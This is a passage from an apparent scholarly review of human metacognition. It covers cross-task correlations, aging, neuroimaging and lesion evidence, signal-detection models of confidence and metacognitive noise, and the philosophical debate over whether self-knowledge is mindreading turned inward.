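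This division is hard to see in the earlier data. Among the 181 students, the three cognitive tasks correlated more strongly with the dot task (0.54 on average) than with one another (0.42), the opposite of what we would expect if perception had its own module. Lund and colleagues' two quizzes, which should belong to the same module, were the most weakly related of all. The estimates from the students are imprecise (for dots and quiz, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.94), so the ten-task study deserves more weight. Even so, the boundary between the two modules is unclear.

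Lisi (2025) found that people were underconfident in perceptual tasks, compared with an ideal observer, and that their confidence was noisier in knowledge tasks. Estimating the calories in food had features of both, so some tasks may not fit neatly into either category.

Another approach is to have people make decisions in two different tasks and then say which decision is more likely to be right. According to Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, people can compare a visual decision with an auditory one as precisely as they can compare two decisions within one sense. This suggests that confidence about sights and sounds uses a common scale. Separate monitors could still share that scale, just as two thermometers can both give readings in Celsius. There is no comparable evidence yet for perception and memory.

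### Self-knowledge does not age as a whole

If metacognition is one ability, it should improve or decline on all tasks together. Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues, in *Does age affect metacognition?* (2025), tested this with 442 people aged 18 to 79, using versions of the same four tasks. Older people did worse on word pairs, dots and letter strings, but better on the quiz. Their metacognitive efficiency was lower for word pairs, slightly higher for the quiz, and did not differ reliably for dots or letter strings.

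These different trends count against strong generality. They also look like a partial dissociation, because performance on dots and letter strings declined with age while efficiency seemed not to. For letter strings, though, the estimated decline in efficiency only just missed the threshold for reliability. For dots, Meunier-Duperray and colleagues point out that older people probably found more displays impossible. Pure guesses are easy to mark as guesses, so the extra guesses may have hidden a real decline in self-monitoring.

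In both memory tasks, efficiency changed in the same direction as performance. Meunier-Duperray and colleagues say this may be an artefact, since the M-ratio does not fully correct for performance. But in Rahnev's perceptual data, the M-ratio rose slightly as tasks got harder. If the same is true of memory, the artefact would have raised older people's efficiency on word pairs, but their efficiency fell. It seems more likely that judging a memory well depends partly on having a good memory.

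The correlations between tasks resembled the earlier ones but were mostly weaker. In the full sample, the word-pair and dot tasks again showed no reliable correlation (0.13), while the other five pairs of tasks had correlations between 0.29 and 0.44. The dot task again correlated with the three cognitive tasks about as strongly as they did with one another, with an average of about 0.3 in both cases.

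In the study by Meunier-Duperray and colleagues, the correlations were higher among the 127 people over 59 (0.30 to 0.60) than among younger people (0.07 to 0.40). The researchers had expected metacognition to be more specialised in older people. They relate the result to the idea that brain activity becomes less specialised with age. However, they did not formally test the difference between the groups, and the estimates for the older group are very uncertain. The interval for the correlation between dots and quiz, for example, runs from 0.15 to 0.87.

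### Several monitors, or none

The weak correlations make a single general faculty unlikely, but they don't show that monitoring is separate from the task, because we would expect them either way. The brain might generate confidence about dots as part of comparing the dots, and confidence about words as part of remembering them, with no separate monitor for either task. Or vision and memory might each have their own monitor, which can fail while the task goes on as before. In both cases, efficiency in the two tasks would be nearly unrelated.

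To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change metacognitive efficiency in one domain and see whether performance in that domain changes too. Patients with anterior prefrontal damage are the clearest human example. Their results fit the second case, with a damaged monitor for perception and an intact one for words.

If performance on two tasks is unrelated, a strong correlation between metacognition on each would be better evidence of separation than a weak one, because something outside both skills would have to be contributing to confidence in each. The dots and the quiz come closest to this case. General intelligence is unlikely to be the shared factor, since Rouault and colleagues report that metacognitive efficiency in perception is unrelated to fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) even in a sample of about 1,000 people. If the factor is the ability to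 recognize hard questions, it is a separate process, but it tracks the difficulty of the question and not the person's own performance.

### Grey matter and metacognitive accuracy

Researchers can also use brain scans to look for a self-monitoring mechanism. If one brain region supports self-monitoring, its structure might vary with how well people judge their own performance but not with how well they do the task.

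In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (2010), Fleming, Weil and colleagues scanned 32 people who had judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. A staircase kept everyone between 70% and 74% correct, but the area under the type 2 ROC ranged from 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.75. People with a larger area had more grey matter, the tissue containing most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. Their white matter also differed in the part of the corpus callosum (the fibres between the brain's two halves) that connects with the front of the frontal lobes.

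Grey matter in the prefrontal region did not correlate with d′ (0.15) or average confidence (−0.02). Fleming, Weil and colleagues acknowledge that the staircase had left little variation in d′, which would make any correlation hard to detect. The contrast people needed was free to vary, but it showed no reliable link with brain structure either, and controlling for it did not remove the link between grey matter and metacognition.

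The link between grey matter and how well people judge themselves is probably weaker than it looked. The strongest point had a t-value of 4.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. But it was picked from many thousands of points across the brain, and picking the highest value in a small sample exaggerates the correlation. We also can't tell from the correlation which came first. More grey matter may help people judge themselves, or experience may change the brain, as it does when people learn to juggle.

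Later attempts to confirm the finding had mixed results. McCurdy and colleagues (2013) also found that people with more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex had better metacognition for perception. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a review of clinical research, describes one study that found this link in people with substance use disorder and another that found no link between prefrontal volume and poor metacognition in psychosis.

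In *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure*, Allen, Glen and colleagues (2017) argue that studies of brain volume are hard to replicate because the measurement depends on the scanner and its settings. They used scans sensitive to tissue composition, such as iron and myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres. Their 48 participants judged the direction of moving dots. Those with better metacognition had signs of more myelin in the right prefrontal cortex, more iron in the precuneus (a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and less myelin in the left hippocampus, which is important for memory.

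Allen and colleagues' prefrontal result is in a different location from the 2010 finding, although they present it as an extension of that finding. By the published coordinates, their strongest point is about 28 millimetres from the 2010 one and only about 3 millimetres from a site they had listed as dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Their study therefore supports a link between metacognition and the right prefrontal cortex, but not one confined to its frontmost part.

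### Different regions for perception and memory

McCurdy and colleagues measured metacognitive efficiency in perception and memory, and found that the two correlated at 0.47. Efficiency in perception was correlated with grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, and efficiency in memory with grey matter in the precuneus. People with more grey matter in one region tended to have more in the other. The statistical model that best fit the data had two specialised regions whose sizes were correlated, with no common faculty. Vaccaro and Fleming (2018) point out in *Thinking about thinking* that a correlation in behaviour doesn't mean that two abilities share the same neural resource. Even the 0.69 correlation between the dots and quiz tasks might have a similar explanation.

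Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2013), in *Medial and lateral networks in anterior prefrontal cortex support metacognitive ability*, found a similar division in functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. People who were good at judging their own perception had stronger connections between the outer part of the anterior prefrontal cortex and regions including the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. People who were good at judging their own memory had stronger connections between the inner part and the precuneus. In this study, metacognitive ability for perception was not correlated with metacognitive ability for memory.

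Even within memory, different metacognitive judgments may depend on different brain regions. In *Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Judgments of Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2017) had people predict which items they would later remember. The accuracy of these predictions was related to grey matter in the left mid-insula, which was not among the regions McCurdy and colleagues had identified.

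All these studies compare people who may differ in many other ways. Stimulation is better evidence because it changes one region in the same person. Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic pulses over the precuneus changed metacognitive efficiency for memory but not for vision. The patients with anterior prefrontal damage showed the reverse pattern. Together, these results form a double dissociation between metacognition for perception and metacognition for memory, although the evidence from brain damage still depends on seven patients.

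### Activity during confidence judgments

While people do a task, functional scans track blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. Vaccaro and Fleming combined 47 scanning studies of metacognition and looked for places where the reported locations of activity clustered. According to *Metacognition*, a 2021 review of research in neuroscience and education, judgments about decisions and about memory both involved the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the insula. Only decision tasks involved the right anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and only memory tasks involved the parahippocampal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus.

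The overlap is limited evidence for a common monitor because each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two separate groups of cells in the same region would look like one. The specialised regions are also hard to interpret. The parahippocampal cortex was associated both with memory tasks and with judgments made after the answer rather than before it, and a pooled analysis can't easily separate the two.

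Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, used a stricter test. They trained a program to distinguish high from low confidence using brain activity during one task, such as perception, and then tested it on the other, such as memory. If confidence has the same pattern of activity in both tasks, the program should still work.

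The program worked across tasks in several regions, including the posterior medial frontal cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. In the right lateral anterior prefrontal cortex, however, it could identify confidence only within the task it was trained on. Morales and colleagues conclude that the brain contains both general and specialised signals of confidence. The specialised signal is in roughly the same part of the brain as the seven patients' damage.

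Their results also complicate the idea that the precuneus is specialized for metacognition about memory. Asking for a confidence judgment increased activity there only in the memory task. But finer patterns of activity in the region carried information about confidence in both tasks, and Allen and colleagues had linked it to metacognition in a task with moving dots. The precuneus may contribute more to judgments about memory than to other judgments, without being exclusive to memory.

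### Confidence or difficulty?

People are less confident when a question is hard, so a region that becomes more active as confidence falls may only be responding to difficulty. Hard trials take longer, require more attention and make people more likely to waver between two answers. These effects occur in both memory and perceptual tasks, so they could produce a signal common to both that has nothing to do with self-monitoring. The posterior medial frontal cortex is a likely example, because its activity rises as confidence falls in both kinds of task. Using the same stimulus on every trial does not fully solve the problem, because noise in perception makes that stimulus harder to judge on some trials than on others.

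High confidence has a similar complication, because someone who is sure of an answer expects to be right, which is much like expecting a reward. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, respond to expected rewards and also tend to be more active when people are confident. Few experiments have separated confidence from expected reward.

Some researchers statistically remove the effect of response time because it is a rough guide to difficulty. Morales and colleagues did not, so their program could have been partly detecting slow answers. But if people use their own slowness as a clue that they may be wrong, removing the effect of response time also removes part of what their confidence is based on.

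A brain signal that tracks confidence may also be unrelated to how informative that confidence is. Ben's "confident" and "unsure" marks were almost useless, but his brain activity must have differed between them for him to make them at all. A scan could find that difference and show how he arrived at his ratings without showing that he monitored his performance well.

A more informative test is whether the signal is clearer in people with better metacognition. Morales and colleagues found some sign that it is. Their program identified confidence more accurately in part of the precuneus for people with a high M-ratio in the memory task, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex for people with a high M-ratio in the perceptual task. They did not correct for the number of places they searched, so these results need confirmation in a new sample.

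## Does a dissociation show two separate systems?

Confidence can become less informative while accuracy stays the same. Whether this shows that one system does the task and another monitors it depends on how the brain turns evidence into confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three kinds of model that describe this process step by step.

### Three ways to compute confidence

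All three models build on signal detection theory. Dots move left (−1) or right (+1), and the observer answers "right" if a noisy signal X is above zero. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1, the observer is correct 84% of the time. Confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, given the information the observer has when rating confidence.

In the simplest model, which Fleming and Daw call first-order, confidence comes from the same signal as the answer. If both directions are equally likely,

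confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²))

where |X| is the distance of the signal from zero. With σ = 1, a signal of 0.5 gives 73% confidence and a signal of 2 gives 98%. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because a signal that favoured the other answer would have led the observer to give that answer. The model therefore can't explain how people notice that they have just pressed the wrong key. It also can't explain a loss of metacognitive sensitivity at constant accuracy, since a noisier signal would harm the answers too.

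The first-order model and the other two all reproduce the behaviour of Lak and colleagues' rats, which waited longer after easy correct choices and left sooner after easy errors. This pattern is therefore no evidence of a separate monitor.

In the postdecisional model, evidence keeps arriving after the answer, and the observer computes confidence from the sum of X and the new signal. For example, if X is 0.5, the observer answers "right". If a signal of −1 then arrives, the total of −0.5 favours "left", and confidence in the answer drops from 73% to 27%. This model allows people to notice errors and to have an M-ratio above 1. An injury that cut off the late evidence would lower the M-ratio to 1 without affecting accuracy, but no further, because confidence would still draw on all the evidence used for the answer. Losing late evidence therefore doesn't explain the low M-ratio of the seven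 patients with anterior prefrontal damage.

The second-order model has two signals, X for the answer and Y for the confidence judgment. The confidence process has no access to X. It has to infer from Y and the chosen answer whether that answer was right, which is the same calculation as judging a colleague's answer after glimpsing the display oneself. If the answer was "right", Bayes' rule gives

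P(moving right | Y, answered "right") ∝ P(moving right | Y) × P(answered "right" | Y, moving right).

Suppose Y is exactly 0, so it favours neither direction. If the noise in X is unrelated to the noise in Y, confidence is 84%, because the observer knows that their answers are usually correct. If the two kinds of noise correlate at 0.6, confidence is 69%, because the answer adds less information to Y. If X and Y are identical, the answer adds nothing and confidence is 50%. The observer in this model can also detect errors. If the noise is unrelated and Y is −1.5 after the observer answers "right", confidence falls to 21%.

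In the second-order model, metacognitive sensitivity can fall while accuracy stays constant if the confidence signal, Y, becomes noisier or more closely correlated with the decision signal, X. A closer correlation lowers sensitivity because a confidence signal that shares the decision's errors can't be used to detect them. Poor insight might therefore result from too little separation between decision-making and monitoring. Fleming and Daw point out that a rival model of confidence in memory predicts that a closer correlation raises sensitivity, so experiments could test which model is right.

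The second-order model also predicts that people will judge their accuracy better after answering than before, because their own answer gives them a clue about whether they are right. Fleming and Daw had already simulated this when they learned of an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Confidence was more informative about accuracy when people rated it after deciding. This fits the prediction, but a later rating also leaves more time for evidence to arrive, so the postdecisional model could explain it too. The effects of premotor stimulation on confidence also fit the second-order model.

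Even the second-order model doesn't require two systems in the brain. Y could come from the same neurons as X a moment later, or be a noisy copy of X. Fleming and Daw leave this open and treat the first-order and postdecisional models as special cases of the second-order one.

### Noise between the answer and the rating

Many researchers now attribute poor metacognition to metacognitive noise, which affects the confidence rating but not the answer. Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, investigated what form this noise takes. Twenty people each did 2,800 trials in which they judged the tilt of a striped patch and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. The researchers divided the ratings into "high" and "low" at 49 different points on the scale and calculated the M-ratio for each point. The M-ratio fell as the dividing point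 rose.

Standard signal detection theory assumes that a person's confidence criteria stay fixed, so it predicts the same M-ratio everywhere on the confidence scale. Adding Gaussian noise makes the prediction worse, because the M-ratio should then rise toward the high-confidence end, when in fact it falls. Shekhar and Rahnev's model correctly predicts this fall by letting each criterion vary from trial to trial according to a lognormal distribution, which makes the criteria for high confidence vary the most.

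The lognormal model also fitted the raw data better. On a version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises models for extra parameters, it beat the model without noise by an average of 29.75 points per person and the model with bell-shaped noise by 17.46. Without one participant, who accounted for much of this advantage, the averages would be about 23.5 and 11.4, still in favour of the lognormal model.

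Shekhar and Rahnev also object that bell-shaped noise can push the evidence across the decision boundary, so that someone answers "left" while the evidence behind their confidence favours "right". They consider this close to nonsensical. In Fleming and Daw's account, people notice their mistakes through such conflicts. Both may be right about different tasks, because Shekhar and Rahnev's participants gave their answer and confidence in a single response, which left little chance to catch an error.

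Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2023), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, trace the noise to a different source. In their model, people divide the strength of the evidence by their estimate of how unreliable it is:

confidence = |evidence − decision criterion| / estimated noise.

If the evidence is 1 unit from the criterion and the true noise is 0.5, confidence should be 2. Someone who estimates the noise at 1 will have a confidence of 1, and an estimate of 0.4 gives 2.5. Boundy-Singer and colleagues call the variability of this estimate meta-uncertainty. Meta-uncertainty doesn't affect the answer, because dividing the evidence's distance from the criterion by a positive noise estimate doesn't change which side the evidence is on. A person with high meta-uncertainty will be too confident on hard trials and not confident enough on easy ones.

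On data from an earlier experiment that varied both the orientation and the contrast of the stimuli, including the division improved the model's fit for all 19 participants, by a median of about 1,180 AIC points. Including meta-uncertainty also improved the fit for all 19, by a median of about 285 points.

Models with metacognitive noise have an awkward consequence for the M-ratio. The answer suffers only from sensory noise, while the rating suffers from sensory and metacognitive noise together. If both are bell-shaped, with standard deviations σₛ and σₘ, efficiency is roughly

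σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₘ²).

With metacognitive noise (σₘ) at 0.5, doubling sensory noise (σₛ) from 0.5 to 1 raises metacognitive efficiency from 0.71 to 0.89. Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev (2019), in *Sensory Noise Increases Metacognitive Efficiency*, derived and confirmed the prediction that efficiency rises with sensory noise. Making someone's perception worse can therefore improve their M-ratio even if their metacognition hasn't changed.

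### Losing metacognition without a faculty to lose

A simple example shows how little a dissociation requires. Suppose a person does 100 trials. She gets 90% right on the 50 trials where the evidence is strong and 60% right on the 50 where it is weak, so her overall accuracy is 75%. She reports high confidence when the evidence is strong and low confidence when it is weak, except on a random fraction q of trials, where she reports the opposite.

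The high-confidence trials are then a mixture of strong trials, in proportion 1 − q, and weak trials, in proportion q. Their accuracy is

0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.9 − 0.3q.

By the same reasoning, accuracy on the low-confidence trials is 0.6 + 0.3q.

| Fraction of reports flipped (q) | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when unsure | Overall accuracy | Share of answers marked confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
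| 0 | 90% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 66% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

At q = 0.5, her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, so she has lost her metacognitive sensitivity, but her accuracy and average confidence are unchanged. A researcher would see a perfect dissociation, even though only the read-out, the step that turns evidence into a report, has failed. No part of her ever examined her own thinking, since even at q = 0 her confidence reflected only the strength of the evidence.

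*Metacognition*, a 2012 overview by Stephen Fleming, Raymond Dolan and Chris Frith, makes the same distinction in general terms. A confidence judgment is about an earlier answer, but a person can make it from information about the stimulus, without representing their own decision. The overview takes the evidence from brain damage to mean that confidence needs its own representation, but adds that this could still be a second representation of the stimulus.

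The flips could also happen after the read-out. Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, distinguishes noise in reading out the evidence from noise in reporting confidence. Someone who knows how sure they are but moves the slider carelessly has only reporting noise. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the seven patients' ratings, which were poor for dots but normal for words. A noisy read-out of visual evidence would explain that pattern.

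Average confidence can change without a matching change in accuracy even if the two don't depend on separate systems. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 studies from the past 15 years that report this pattern. He thinks the best explanation for most of them is variance neglect, where people don't fully adjust their confidence criteria when their evidence becomes more variable.

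Suppose the evidence has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in one condition, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in another. Accuracy is 84% in both. If people report high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 2 units from zero, they will do so on 16% of trials in the first condition and 52% in the second, even though they base their answers and their confidence on the same evidence. Rahnev describes experiments in which artificial neural networks showed the same dissociations as people. The researchers could inspect the networks' internal evidence, and they confirmed that greater variance was the cause.

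A noisy read-out can't account for people who know at once that they were wrong, or for "blind insight", in which people answer at or near chance but are still more confident when they are right. In both cases, confidence must use information that the answer did not. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) describes earlier work by the same team in which some features of a stimulus accounted for variation in performance and others for variation in metacognition. These findings are better evidence of separate processing than a loss of sensitivity is, though evidence that arrives too late to affect the answer can explain at least the error detection.

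### What dissociations can prove

In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice explained why a single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems. If a patient with brain damage can do task A but not task B, B may simply be more demanding, so a general loss of capacity affects it first. Tiredness, for example, could leave someone able to add but not multiply even if both relied on the same brain system. A double dissociation, in which another patient can do B but not A, rules out this explanation. But Shallice warned that even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the mind has separate modules, since damage to different parts of one continuous system can also produce it.

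Rating confidence may well be more demanding than making the choice itself. To say which of two squares holds more dots, a person only has to know which side the evidence favours, but to rate their confidence they also have to judge how strongly it favours that side. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, tested whether this difference explains the extra noise in confidence. They recruited 319 people online to compare squares holding 100 and 85 dots. In one condition, people also said whether they were more or less than 75% sure. In others, they only chose a side, and a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct or would earn three points instead of one.

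To earn the most points, a person should answer against such a cue only if the dots alone make them at least 75% sure, which is also the threshold for high confidence. Both judgments therefore require the same fine assessment of the evidence. Zheng and colleagues applied Shekhar and Rahnev's noise model to each condition and found no reliable difference in noise between confidence judgments and answers that went with or against a cue.

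This weakens the argument that extra noise in confidence must come from a separate metacognitive system. It doesn't show that there is only one system, because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, two systems could be equally noisy for different reasons. Their estimates were imprecise, with only 100 to 150 trials per person in each condition and 68 to 98 people in each comparison. Still, 68 people are enough to detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations 80% of the time, so a large difference in noise is unlikely.

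John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988. If a single process determines performance on two tasks, the scores should always move together or always move in opposite directions. If they move together in some comparisons and in opposite directions in others, a pattern Dunn and Kirsner called a reversed association, at least two processes must be involved.

Confidence and accuracy pass this test easily, but they also pass it in the person with the faulty read-out. With q at 0.1, her answers are right 24 percentage points more often when she is confident than when she is unsure. If the evidence improves so that she gets 98% of the strong trials and 62% of the weak ones right, her accuracy rises from 75% to 80% and the gap widens to 29 points. If q also rises to 0.4, her accuracy still rises to 80% but the gap shrinks to 7 points, so one score improves while the other gets worse.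 The test correctly detects two things that can vary, the quality of the evidence and the rate of flipping, but it doesn't show whether the rate of flipping deserves to be called a faculty.

Performance and metacognition are also an unusual pair of abilities because one depends on the other. Confidence draws on the evidence used for the task, but a person can answer from that evidence without judging their confidence. It is therefore easy to imagine someone losing metacognition and keeping performance. It is hard to imagine someone losing performance completely and keeping metacognition, because with no usable evidence they would have nothing to base their confidence on, unless blind insight is real and widespread. A person whose performance has fallen can still have an M-ratio of 1, but this means only that their confidence makes full use of the little evidence that remains.

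The double dissociation that researchers have reported is between metacognition for perception and metacognition for memory, not between metacognition and task performance. It suggests that the read-out for one kind of evidence can fail while the other still works, but it doesn't show that either read-out is independent of the evidence it uses.

### Improving metacognition with a drug or with practice

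Most of the evidence so far comes from damage or disruption, which might also impair task performance in ways that a staircase hides. An intervention that improved metacognition without changing accuracy would be harder to dismiss on these grounds.

In 2017, Hauser and colleagues reported that metacognition improved with propranolol, which blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. Volunteers took propranolol, a placebo, or amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, and then judged the overall direction of moving dots. A staircase controlled the difficulty. The propranolol group had a larger area under the type 2 ROC than the placebo group, with no reliable difference in task performance. Amisulpride had no reliable effect on either measure. With only about 20 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard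 deviations, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Carpenter and colleagues (2019) instead trained people on a perceptual task over eight sessions, giving 29 of them feedback on their confidence judgments and 32 feedback only on their answers. The first group's confidence became better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to new stimuli and to a memory task they had not practised. Both their M-ratio and their average confidence rose. This looked like evidence that self-monitoring is a general skill that people can train on its own.

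Rouy and colleagues (2022) identified two problems with Carpenter and colleagues' training experiment. Participants weren't rewarded for their ratings in the initial session, so their later improvement might have come from greater motivation. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match how ratings earned rewards, so people may simply have learned how the rewards worked. Rouy and colleagues corrected both problems in a preregistered replication and found moderate evidence that training had no effect on metacognitive performance. For now, there is no good reason to think this kind of practice improves metacognitive sensitivity.

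Even a well-replicated improvement would not show how many systems there are. In the read-out example, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 raises accuracy on confident answers from 84% to 87% and lowers it on unsure answers from 66% to 63%, while overall accuracy stays at 75%. Propranolol might have the same effect by removing fluctuations in arousal that distorted people's ratings. An improvement would show that people's confidence had been missing information available to them, and that this loss is at least partly reversible.

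### Is metacognition mindreading turned on oneself?

If there is a separate system for metacognition, it may not have evolved for that purpose. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues, most fully in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), that people know their own thoughts through mindreading, the same faculty they use to work out what others are thinking. In his view, people have direct access only to what they perceive, feel or imagine. They infer their other thoughts from their behaviour, circumstances and sensations, much as they would infer somebody else's thoughts.

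Carruthers relies heavily on cases in which people misread themselves without noticing. Fleming and Dolan describe experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the face or supermarket product that a person had just chosen. People often failed to notice and explained why they had preferred an option they had rejected. We would expect such explanations from people interpreting their own behaviour, but not from people with direct access to their reasons. However, explaining a preference is quite different from rating one's confidence in a judgment about dots, and confidence ratings are usually informative.

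Joëlle Proust, in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), argues that metacognition is a distinct capacity and that its basic form requires no concept of a mind. While people try to remember or perceive something, they have feelings of ease, familiarity or doubt that reflect how well the process is going. These feelings guide what they do next, such as whether to keep searching. An observer has no such feelings about another person's memory, so in Proust's view judging oneself can't be the same process as judging others. Proust also points to animals such as macaques, which can monitor their own uncertainty but show little sign of attributing beliefs to others.

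Carruthers replies that anxiety is enough to explain the animals' bets, and that a monkey can feel anxious about weak evidence without representing its own state of mind. The person with the read-out in the earlier example fits this description well. Proust could accept the description and still call the feeling metacognitive, because it evaluates the animal's own processing. So part of the dispute is about what "metacognition" should cover.

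Fleming and Daw's second-order model uses the same calculation to judge one's own answer and another person's, which seems to favour Carruthers. But the calculation needs only a signal and an answer, so a system without any concept of belief could do it. The signal behind an answer and the signal used to judge it may also be much more closely related within one person than between two people, which would give Proust the special access her view requires.

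The two views' predictions differ more clearly when mindreading is impaired or occupied by another task. In 2021, Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers, reported that autistic children, who tend to find mindreading harder, were less accurate than other children on a metacognitive task that asked for explicit judgments. They were not reliably worse on an implicit task like those used with animals. When adults without autism did a mindreading task at the same time, their explicit judgments also got worse, but their performance on the implicit task did not. Mattes and Soutschek's stimulation results favor the other view, because confidence fell with no change in mindreading, but the stimulated region could contribute to confidence in a way unrelated to either theory.

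Carruthers and Proust can both use Nicholson and colleagues' results as evidence. Carruthers can take them to show that real metacognition depends on mindreading and that the implicit tasks never measured it, while Proust can take them to show that a basic form of self-monitoring works without mindreading and that explicit judgments build on it. The weak correlations between metacognition in different tasks fit Proust's view somewhat better, because feelings that arise within each activity could easily differ in quality. We might expect a single mindreading faculty to perform more evenly, although Carruthers can reply that some tasks give it better clues than others.

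## What does performance lose when self-monitoring fails?

In most of the experiments described so far, people couldn't use their confidence to improve their performance. They gave a final answer, then rated their confidence and moved on to an unrelated trial without learning whether they had been right. Many displays also lasted for a fixed time, so people couldn't look longer at the ones they found hard.

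This design helps researchers measure metacognition separately from task performance, but it removes almost every way one could help the other. Someone who lost all self-monitoring would probably keep the same score. When accuracy on such a task survives brain damage or stimulation, we learn that people can compare dots without monitoring themselves well, but we learn very little about tasks in which they could act on their doubts.

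### What Ann and Ben can do with their doubts

Ann and Ben each got 75 of 100 questions right and marked 65 answers "confident". If they act only on their confident answers, Ann is right on 60 of 65 (92%) and Ben on 49 of 65 (75%). The table gives their results under several rules. In the last row, an expert corrects every error among the 35 answers each marked "unsure".

| Rule | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
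| Answer everything, lose 1 point per error | 50 points | 50 points |
| Answer only when confident, lose 1 point per error | 55 points | 33 points |
| Answer everything, lose 3 points per error | 0 points | 0 points |
| Answer only when confident, lose 3 points per error | 45 points | 1 point |
| Expert checks the unsure answers | 95 right | 84 right |

If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a 1-point penalty, this threshold is 50%. Ann's unsure answers are right 43% of the time, so she gains by leaving them out. Ben's are right 74% of the time, so he loses 17 points if he acts on his doubts and leaves them out. Having the expert check his 35 unsure answers doesn't help him much either, because checking 35 of his answers at random would fix about as many errors.

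The value of monitoring therefore grows with the freedom to abstain, check, ask or retry. It also depends on the penalty for errors and on how much checking is possible. If errors carry no penalty, Ann should answer every question. If the expert could check all 100 answers, Ann and Ben would both get a perfect score.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, found that people's memory reports were substantially more accurate when they could withhold answers than when they had to answer everything. But they usually reported fewer correct answers, just as Ann gives only 60 when she withholds the answers she is unsure of. In experiments and simulations, both effects depended critically on how much people had to gain from being accurate and how well they monitored their memory.

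In a study that Lak and colleagues discuss, Komura and colleagues silenced the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, in monkeys that could opt out of trials. The monkeys sorted the stimuli as accurately as before but opted out more often. An animal that opts out when it would have been right gives up part of its reward, so poor monitoring could have reduced the monkeys' reward. However, Lak and colleagues point out that the monkeys may instead have become less attentive or less willing to take risks.

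### Looking again before deciding

A person who feels unsure can often get more information before committing to an answer. As in the scanning studies, though, the effect of confidence is hard to separate from that of difficulty. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, tried to separate the two by comparing weak evidence with variable evidence. In this kind of task, people judge whether a set of coloured shapes is redder or bluer on average. The evidence is weak when the average is close to the boundary between red and blue, and variable when the average is clearer but the shapes have a wide mix of colours.

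The researchers matched accuracy in these two conditions, but when the evidence was variable, people were less confident and more often chose to get further information before answering. The first experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 gave the same result. Variance neglect, Rahnev's explanation for many other changes in confidence, would predict more confidence with variable evidence. Perhaps people allow for variability more readily when they can see the mixture of colours.

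The experiment manipulated how variable the evidence was, so the variability did cause people to seek more information. But the mixture of colours might have made them want another look directly, rather than by lowering their confidence. A follow-up gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, showed people eight coloured shapes for a fifth of a second. After a quick first answer, people could, on three-quarters of the trials, give up 1 point to see an easier version. They then gave a final answer, gaining 5 points if it was right and losing 5 if it was wrong. Because a right answer scores 10 points more than a wrong one, a second look is worth the point only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Anyone who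 is already more than 90% sure should therefore decline.

The 15 people analysed bought another look on 43% of these trials, though individuals ranged from 2% to 94%. They did so more often in conditions where their confidence was lower, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, response time and difficulty. Variable evidence again led to more looking than weak evidence (p = 0.027), but this time confidence did not differ between the two conditions (p = 0.57). With so few people, the study could have missed a small difference, but the result fits the idea that variability can make people look again without first lowering their confidence.

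Desender and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a program to distinguish high from low confidence on trials where people couldn't look again, then tested it on trials where they could. It predicted requests for another look better than chance, but only from activity roughly 350 to 700 milliseconds after the first answer. Removing the effects of difficulty did not change this result. The doubt that leads people to look again may therefore form largely after they answer, as Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model allows.

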